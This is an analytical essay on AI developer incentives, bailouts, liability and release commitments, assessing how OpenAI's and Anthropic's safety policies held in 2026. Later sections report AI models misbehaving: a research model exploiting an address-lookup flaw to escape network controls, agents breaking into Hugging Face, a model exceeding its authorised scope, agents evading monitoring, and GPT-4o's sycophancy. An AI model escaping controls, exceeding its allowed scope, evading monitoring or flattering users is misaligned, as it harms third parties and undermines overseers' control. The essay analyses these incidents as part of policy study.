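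The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported in June 2026 that talks over a stake had gone on for over a year without setting terms. It also reported that OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money if the company failed, so it would have another reason to rescue it.

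Officials have been firmer about legal responsibility. In September 2026, Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). The task force's advice two months later was more lenient, at least towards companies that report attacks.

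By late November, AI shares had fallen sharply and the argument had become more partisan. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urged Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, to reject any public rescue in advance. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argued that looser rules can amount to a covert rescue, but conceded that the bill they criticised, which the Senate had passed, doesn't explicitly require taxpayers to bail out AI companies. Easier permits for data centres would help healthy companies as well as failing ones, so the bill is weak evidence of a planned rescue.

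### Guarantees in force and expectations of rescue

The firmest guarantees in the AI industry come from other companies. Google, for example, backs the leases on some data centres. In an opinion article against public rescues, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz says the chipmaker Nvidia has disclosed guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion.

| Support | Position in late 2026 | What it would cover |
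|---|---|---|
| Google's backing of data-centre leases | In force | Rent on those sites |
| Nvidia's guarantees | In force, according to Horowitz | Other companies' obligations |
| Federal stakes in Intel and IBM | Held | Nothing automatically, though the state loses if the companies fail |
| Federal stake in OpenAI | Under negotiation in June, with no terms set | Nothing automatically |
| Federal guarantees for OpenAI's data centres | Both sides rejected the idea in November 2025 | Lenders' losses, if the state ever granted them |
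| Leniency after AI-driven cyberattacks | Recommended to agencies | Regulatory penalties, for at least a year |

Bond prices show how much lenders value a written guarantee. *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？* (董) reports Morgan Stanley figures for 28 September 2026 on bonds that finance data centres. Investors demanded an extra return of about 1.95 percentage points on bonds backed by Google, and about 4 points when the tenant was CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is about $20 million a year.

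Expectations of a state rescue are harder to detect. If lenders were sure the government would repay a company's debts, insurance against its default would be cheap. But *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports that on 25 November, insuring $1 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $131,400 a year. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reported that the same insurance for the software company Oracle cost about $35,600, and that a year earlier it had cost less than $8,000.

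Lenders therefore don't seem to count on a rescue that would repay them in full. But these prices come from a thin market, and neither company is a leading model developer, so we can infer little from them about OpenAI or Anthropic. A low price wouldn't prove that lenders expected a rescue either, because they may just expect a profitable company to repay its own debts. Insuring the debt of Alphabet, Google's very profitable parent company, cost only about $9,400.

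### Motives a government might have

Jobs are probably the weakest motive for rescuing an AI developer, because it employs far fewer people than a large carmaker. Financial spillovers are a stronger motive. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals, involving about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another or depend on one another's orders. If one large buyer of computing power failed, the owners of data centres built for it might be unable to repay their lenders. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026), however, reports that Bessent played down any "systemic" danger in October.

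Officials speak most openly about national security. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI and says they must keep their lead. President Trump has also shown that he will intervene in a company he considers important. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he lobbied Nvidia's board, which then reinstated the chief executive who had resigned 11 days earlier.

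None of this commits the government to pay. A government worried about security would want to keep the models, staff and data centres working, but it could let a rival take them over while the shareholders lost everything. It also has less reason to save any one developer while several others can do similar work.

### What a financial rescue changes before a release

In Ramakrishnan's example, expecting a state rescue has less effect than limited liability, which has already led the developer to reject the two stronger programmes. If a rescue would let the owners keep their $5 billion, they would have to think it more than 80 per cent likely before they rejected the basic programme too. If they expected to lose their shares in any rescue, the prospect of one wouldn't affect their choice. Their lenders, though, would have less reason to ask about safety before lending.

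The prospect of a public rescue probably matters very little for an ordinary release. The GPT-4o update that flattered users did not threaten to bankrupt OpenAI. A company can also survive while its product is withdrawn, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 for 18 days. A release team that fears losing its product still has a reason to test, even if it is sure the state would save the company.

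Refusing all rescues wouldn't guarantee more testing either. A nearly bankrupt developer has little left to lose and may need the income from an early launch. In the example, a developer with less than $1 billion left would drop even the basic programme. Someone judging a release should therefore look at the developer's cash and debts due soon, as well as its test results.

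## Designing commitments that still hold after release

A commitment is an arrangement that keeps a party to a course it would later prefer to abandon. Before a release, a developer can easily promise to withdraw a bad model or pay for the harm it does. Keeping that promise afterwards may cost a lot, and the people who could enforce it may prefer to let it drop. In the banking model, a clause forbidding a second loan failed because both the bank and the entrepreneur gained by ignoring it. A commitment is more likely to hold if someone who doesn't gain from abandoning it has a say in any change.

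### Requiring an outsider's consent

A company could promise that if a serious fault appears, it will keep the model running only with the consent of someone who doesn't profit from it, such as a regulator, an independent reviewer or a trustee for the people the fault could harm. An outsider's veto, unlike splitting a loan between two banks, can work even when continuing would be very profitable, because the outsider gets none of the profit.

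The agreement has to specify what happens if the outsider does nothing. If the outsider must act to stop a faulty model, the model keeps running while the outsider hesitates. The agreement could instead make permission to run the model lapse after ten days if the outsider does nothing. A clause in the company's charter would let the outsider enforce this in court, which could take weeks. An outsider who held one of two digital keys needed to keep the model running could act within minutes, but this would give an attacker another way to shut the service down.

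The company might also try to pay the outsider for consent. In the earlier banking example, finishing a poor project left the bank 0.2 better off than stopping it and the entrepreneur 0.7 better off, so together they could offer an outsider up to 0.9. The agreement should therefore forbid payment for consent, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss the outsider or change the rule alone. An outsider who hopes for more work from the company is easy to influence. A single fixed term, with the fee paid in advance, would reduce that problem.

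An outsider who gains nothing from the model may suspend it too readily. Suppose a week's suspension costs the company and its customers $10 million, while a fault would cause $50 million of harm in that week. Suspension is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 20 per cent. A reviewer who expects blame for any harm, but no credit for keeping a useful service running, may suspend the model even when that chance is only 2 per cent.

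### Charging for harm despite a prompt repair

Developers could instead be required to pay for the harm a fault does before it is repaired, however quickly they repair it. In the care model, with the patch that mainly protects the developer, a defect costs the developer $20 million instead of $100 million. A charge of $80 million per failure brings that loss back to $100 million.

| | No patch | Patch without a charge | Patch with an $80m charge |
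|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss from a defect | $100m | $20m | $100m |
| Test spending | $6.44m | $3.22m | $6.44m |
| Chance of a defect | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected harm to everyone | $4m | $10m | $2m |
| Test spending plus expected harm | $10.44m | $13.22m | $8.44m |

The harm in the table excludes the charge, which only moves money from the developer to others. With the charge, the developer tests as if it had no patch, but the patch still halves the harm from any defect that gets through. On average, the developer is $3.22 million worse off than with a patch and no charge. If the charge goes to the victims, everyone else is $8 million better off.

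The charge doesn't have to be exactly right. At $40 million, the total cost is $8.75 million, far below the $13.22 million without a charge. A more serious problem is that many failures never lead to a payment. If only one in four does, an $80 million charge has the same effect as a $20 million charge that is always paid, and the total cost is $9.61 million. The charge would have to be $320 million to make up for the missed payments, and a charge that large would also give the developer a strong reason to hide its failures.

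Victims can enforce a charge through the courts, and a regulator can enforce one through fines. The regulator can waive a fine to reward a quick patch, but can't normally waive the damages a company owes to thousands of people. Those people may still settle for less than their losses because they need the money soon. Like strict liability, a full charge can also keep some useful models off the market.

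### Insurance and bonds

A charge has little effect on a developer that couldn't pay it. Compulsory insurance would make the money available, but it creates a moral hazard of its own. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $80 million for a premium that doesn't depend on testing. A defect then costs the developer only $20 million again, so it halves its test spending and the chance of a defect rises to 10 per cent. The insurer has to charge $8 million to break even, which brings the developer's total cost to $13.22 million.

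An insurer that can check the tests before setting its price could charge $1.6 million to a developer that spends $6.44 million on them. The developer's total cost would be $8.44 million, so it saves almost $4.8 million by letting the insurer check. If the insurer can't check, it can refuse to cover half the charge. The developer then spends $5.42 million on testing, and the chance of a defect is 3.3 per cent.

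A developer's insurer loses money if the developer is careless, so it has a reason to enforce the agreed tests. But insurers that compete for a few large customers may ask fewer questions. Insurers also have little experience of AI failures on which to base their prices. No insurer is likely to cover a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If the state promised to pay part of such a loss, insurers would have less reason to check for the danger.

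A bond does not depend on the developer staying solvent. The developer deposits $80 million with a third party before release and loses it if the model fails. If the money would earn six percentage points more a year in the business than on deposit, tying it up for a year costs $4.8 million, almost exactly what the charge saved. Tying it up for three months costs $1.2 million, so a bond is better suited to faults that appear soon after release than to those that take longer to appear.

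The bond could fail if its holder returned it too easily. A government that wants the developer to succeed may decide that a fault was too small to count. Victims would have a reason to contest that decision if the forfeited money went to them. Defining failure before release would also leave less to argue about.

### Agreeing on later changes before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit some later changes for review in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for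 each one.

The FDA issued its final guidance on AI for medical devices on 18 August 2025, following a version in December 2024. AI software may by its nature need repeated adjustment, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application and includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

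The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test set. The plan would not let the manufacturer extend the program to tumours. The engineers choose the test before they know which versions will fail it, and they can't lower the pass mark later without asking the FDA.

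Developers could still get around the plan by describing the permitted changes so broadly that almost anything fits. They could also keep testing new versions until one passes. If a version that isn't good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 64 per cent. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

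A plan takes work to write, but it makes foreseen repairs faster because the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for another approval. Repairs for unforeseen faults may fall outside the plan and still have to wait.

No American agency approves chatbots before release, so a customer would have to enforce a similar plan by contract. A hospital, for instance, could reserve the right to leave without penalty if the developer made an unlisted change. For GPT-4o, a plan might have allowed fresh training data but treated a reward based on user ratings as an unlisted change. It could also have required the developer to test all the changes together. Those tests would have prevented the release only if one of them measured sycophancy.

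### Withdrawal triggers and outside audits

A developer can also state in advance which results would lead it to block a release or withdraw a model. A more sensitive trigger misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms. Suppose a model normally gives two dangerous answers per million conversations, and reviewers check a million conversations a week. If the developer withdraws the model whenever reviewers find five or more, a normal model would reach that threshold by chance in about 5 per cent of weeks, and would very likely do so at least once in a year.

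Raising the trigger to eight cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5 per cent. If a fault raised the true rate to ten per million, this trigger would catch it in the first week 78 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the lower trigger. A company could use both, restricting the model at five and withdrawing it at eight.

Someone also has to check whether the company obeys its own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires this of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they review the results before deploying a model.

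Each year an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

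The governor signed the Act in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, though the Act protects employees whose jobs cover the most serious safety risks if they report violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the care model, even if every failure brought a $1 million penalty, the developer would spend only about $100,000 more on testing, and the chance of a defect would fall from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Bad publicity from a critical audit might cost the developer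 more than the penalty.

The Act also lets developers change their own frameworks. If a new model exceeded a threshold, the company could raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. The public could see what the company had done, but nothing in the Act appears to let officials order the withdrawal of a dangerous model. The Act covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so most chatbot faults, including the flattery in GPT-4o, fall outside it.

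Federal politics could weaken the Act further. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Skadden. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that Illinois and other states were going ahead despite the president's warning. The Act lets developers follow a federal rule instead if that rule is at least substantially equivalent and includes outside audits. Congress could still replace the Act with something weaker.

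According to WTOP News, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". The criticism is fair where a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards. An auditor can check a numerical trigger more objectively. But vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones, so the audit duty may encourage developers to write vague frameworks unless customers or officials ask for numbers.

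### Minimum standards for developers and deployers

Many AI products pass through two companies, a developer that builds a general model and a deployer that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. In the paper's model, the developer invests first, the deployer builds on that work, and the two share the revenue.

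The table below extends a simple example from Laufer and colleagues and assumes the companies split revenue equally. Revenue equals the final level of safety, on an arbitrary scale, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
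| 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the deployer only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the deployer alone must reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer does no safety work, because it knows the deployer must make up the difference before selling anything. The final product is slightly less safe than with no rule, and the deployer barely makes a profit. A somewhat weaker minimum of 0.38 does more damage, lowering safety from 0.50 to 0.38, though a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing.

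A strict rule for the deployer alone can make the product as safe as rules for both companies can, but it leaves the deployer with no profit, so any further cost would drive it out of the market. With rules for both, safety doubles and each company earns more than it did without regulation.

The companies couldn't get the same result by agreeing to do more. Suppose each promises to add 0.5. Once the developer has done so, the deployer earns 0.313 by adding only 0.25, but 0.250 by adding the promised 0.5. If the deployer adds only 0.25, the developer earns 0.125, less than it earned without the agreement. Expecting this, the developer doesn't invest the extra amount. A binding rule for the deployer removes that risk, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device.

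Weak rules can reduce safety beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues also let companies invest in performance, with costs that rise faster as they invest more. They prove that whenever both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule for the deployer alone reduces safety. Weak rules for both companies can also reduce it, whereas a rule for the developer alone can't. Letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue didn't prevent the problem in nearly 50,000 simulated cases.

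A regulator has to enforce these standards. The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and impose strict penalties, but real regulators may do neither. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders, so the public may not be better off even if both companies earn higher profits.

A standard can become too weak through lobbying or because nobody updates it. In the same equations, a minimum of 0.8 for the deployer alone raises safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If customers later value safety twice as much, the companies would reach a safety level of 1 without a rule. The old minimum would keep safety at 0.8, because the developer could again leave the work to the deployer. A regulator therefore needs to compare its standard regularly with what companies would do without it.

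In the model, each company gains from a rule that also binds the other, which is one reason companies might ask for regulation. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Anthropic supported it too. But the law regulates large developers and not the deployers who adapt their AI models, so it fits the model loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply prefer similar rules in several states to a different set in each.

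### When a commitment is too rigid

A fixed test can keep a worse model in use. Suppose a new version would cut harm from $10 million a month to $4 million, but fails an old test of something that no longer matters. Each month of waiting for someone to change the test results in $6 million of avoidable harm. Developers may also stop working on systems that would help many people but could never pass a test designed for an earlier kind of model.

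Rigid rules can also delay urgent repairs. Suppose the required tests take five days, and releasing a patch without them has a 5 per cent chance of causing $50 million of new harm. Skipping the tests adds $2.5 million of expected harm, or $500,000 for each day saved. The developer should release the patch immediately and test it afterwards if the existing fault does more than $500,000 of harm a day, and otherwise test first.

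As with car software, the developer could be free to restrict a model immediately but need outside consent to lift the restriction. An emergency patch could go out at once but expire after two weeks unless it passed the usual tests. Before anyone knows how the next model will score, the parties could also set dates for revising the tests. If they revise a test only after a model has failed it, the developer can present almost any weakening of it as an update.

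The developer will be tempted to call many situations emergencies, particularly when a rival has just launched something. Someone outside the company should therefore confirm each emergency within a few days. Publishing the number of emergency patches would also help, because it would reveal a developer that uses the emergency exception every month and has in effect gone back to releasing first and testing later.

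## Judging whether developers' release commitments have held

An emergency exception that a developer uses every month is one sign that a commitment has failed. Most failures are harder to see, because the promise never made clear what would count as breaking it. Four questions help to judge any promise about a release:

1. Can someone measure whether the condition that triggers it has been met?
2. Who decides that it has?
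3. What must the company then do?
4. Can the party that decides also waive or rewrite the promise?

The promise "We will withdraw any model that proves unsafe" answers only the third question. A better promise would be to close access once reviewers find eight dangerous answers in a million conversations, and to reopen it only if an outsider agrees. But a company can still break a precise promise or keep a vague one, so it also matters what the company did when restraint became expensive.

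### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

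By then the trigger had become harder to measure. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. It also allowed six months' worth of improvement, up from three, to build up before a full reassessment. Anthropic reasonably explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, but the changes left more to the company's own judgement.

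Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, and that if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

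Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

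Neither situation seems likely soon. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has complained that it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If developers can't see one another's safeguards, none of them can have strong evidence that all the others are safe.

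The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company. It is a weaker reason to release a particular model, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't cancel the harm done by one's own. A pledge to pause also matters most when keeping it means falling behind, and version 3.0 no longer requires a delay in that case.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. By July 2026, the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months. Some of those changes may be improvements, but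 the policy offers weak protection if the company can revise it so easily.

Version 3.0 did add duties that outsiders can check more easily than the old pledge. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public goals for its safety work, and report whether it has met them. If the public version of a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must comment on it publicly. These duties make a careless decision easier to notice, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

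### OpenAI's rules and the clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

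A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tests can provide evidence of this, but someone has to judge how many systems are "many" and how well defended they must be.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, and the group can't block a decision by withholding its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. This is a real check, but the board's members belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

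The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this waiver soon after OpenAI published it.

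The conditions make the waiver more transparent than a quiet change of policy, but they could still let risk build up. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent. If five other developers then relax their safeguards and each adds 0.4 percentage points, the chance rises to 7 per cent, even though each could call its own contribution small.

The 2025 online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

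### Astra at the Critical level

That expectation was first tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses.

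On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued other training and testing under tighter controls. If the controls it listed on 7 August count as safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it had no duty to stop everything. But the framework gives detailed controls only for the High level, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised version before it designated Astra. On 18 August it still described the revision as future work. OpenAI therefore seems to have set the standard while it was developing the first model that had to meet it.

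OpenAI published some evidence. In its tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

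These are large improvements, but the framework had no minimum score. If OpenAI had required a refusal rate of 95 per cent in advance, Astra would have failed. The company could reasonably argue that other safeguards would catch many of the requests Astra didn't refuse. But without a figure set beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether Astra met an existing standard or OpenAI chose the standard to fit Astra's results.

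### Pauses and a cancelled launch

The decisions that cost the companies something tell us more than their policies do. The table gives the most likely reason for each.

| Decision in 2026 | What came just before it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements (7 August) | Tests suggesting Critical cyber capabilities | A prior rule |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra tests | Mainly an incident |
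| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | A model in training got past network controls | An incident |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Fresh judgement, within a broad rule |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January | A decision to raise its own standards | Fresh judgement |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, the company described the two-week pause only as a response to the break-in. OpenAI said the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

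OpenAI's September stop in training lasted 11 days and followed a smaller escape. A research model used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited internet access, and reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found.

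GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint by OpenAI, because the company gave up a planned launch before the model reached customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, named it as a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, and this is the strongest public sign so far that they can. But OpenAI has not published the score the model needed, so outsiders could not tell from a later release whether the model had improved or the standard had fallen.

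Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction to harm. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the decision came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when every leading developer had reason to worry about security.

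The delay also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0. The company had declined to promise a pause without assurances about its rivals, but then delayed its next model without any. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks it can tolerate a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. In that case, the delay is little evidence that it would accept a much longer one.

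### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, without live internet access. It has also built a "Control Room" system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which speeds up only the last step of a correction.

In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

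The company has been slower to turn its new practices into rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. At the time, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Those reviews are still internal, though the board's safety committee may oversee them.

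### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The two companies have carried out these commitments differently.

| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees with the widest access, and others with less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
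| Access | Office space, company laptops and tools much like those of its own risk team | Models, code, data and staff, depending on the evaluation |
| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information | Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. If Anthropic removes something from a METR report, METR can publicly dispute the decision without revealing what was removed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

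In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen access over time.

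Evaluators can help establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they make it harder for a company to hide that it has. But neither company has announced that an evaluator can block a release, so only a developer's conscience, its concern for its reputation or a regulator that reads the evaluators' findings can restrain it. The companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, so they can presumably end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would be embarrassing.

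The White House accord commits companies to less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it in September. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could do that and still release a model its auditor thought dangerous. The accord appears to set no level of risk at which a release must stop, and it is voluntary, so any company can withdraw.

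The accord may even have made it easier to keep a weaker promise instead of a stronger one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting its four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. Thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge. But OpenAI signed up the evaluators within two months of the accord, and public pressure from a White House promise may have helped.

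Both companies now want rules that also bind their competitors. Amodei has proposed a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. This would take the decision away from the company that profits from the release. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits that a developer's models could exceed only after the developer had shown that its safeguards were adequate, but it leaves open who would enforce these rules. It suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

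### Restraint before harm or after it

On a favourable reading, both companies gave up time and money when no law forced them to. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, before anyone had reported harm from the model, and then held back its successor. Anthropic delayed a model it had not begun to train. Companies that expected others to bear the consequences of their failures would have had little reason to do any of this.

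The order of events supports the less favourable reading. OpenAI's broadest training stops each followed an escape, and the first came only after its agents had broken into another company despite weeks of warnings. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The stops were also short, and OpenAI restarted training based on its own judgement that the new safeguards were good enough.

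OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will make moderate sacrifices when they can see a danger, and at least twice they did so before a release had hurt anyone. There is much less evidence that written promises restrained them. Only the pause of 7 August clearly follows from a rule published beforehand, and even then OpenAI decided for itself how much work the rule required it to stop. Anthropic removed its strictest rule before it had to choose between pausing alone and falling behind.

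Anthropic's next decision could provide better evidence. If it publishes the security and alignment standards its new model must meet before training begins in January, and then delays training further because it has missed one, outsiders will be able to see that the standards affected its decision. If it begins on schedule without publishing them, outsiders will again have to rely on the company's claim that it was ready.
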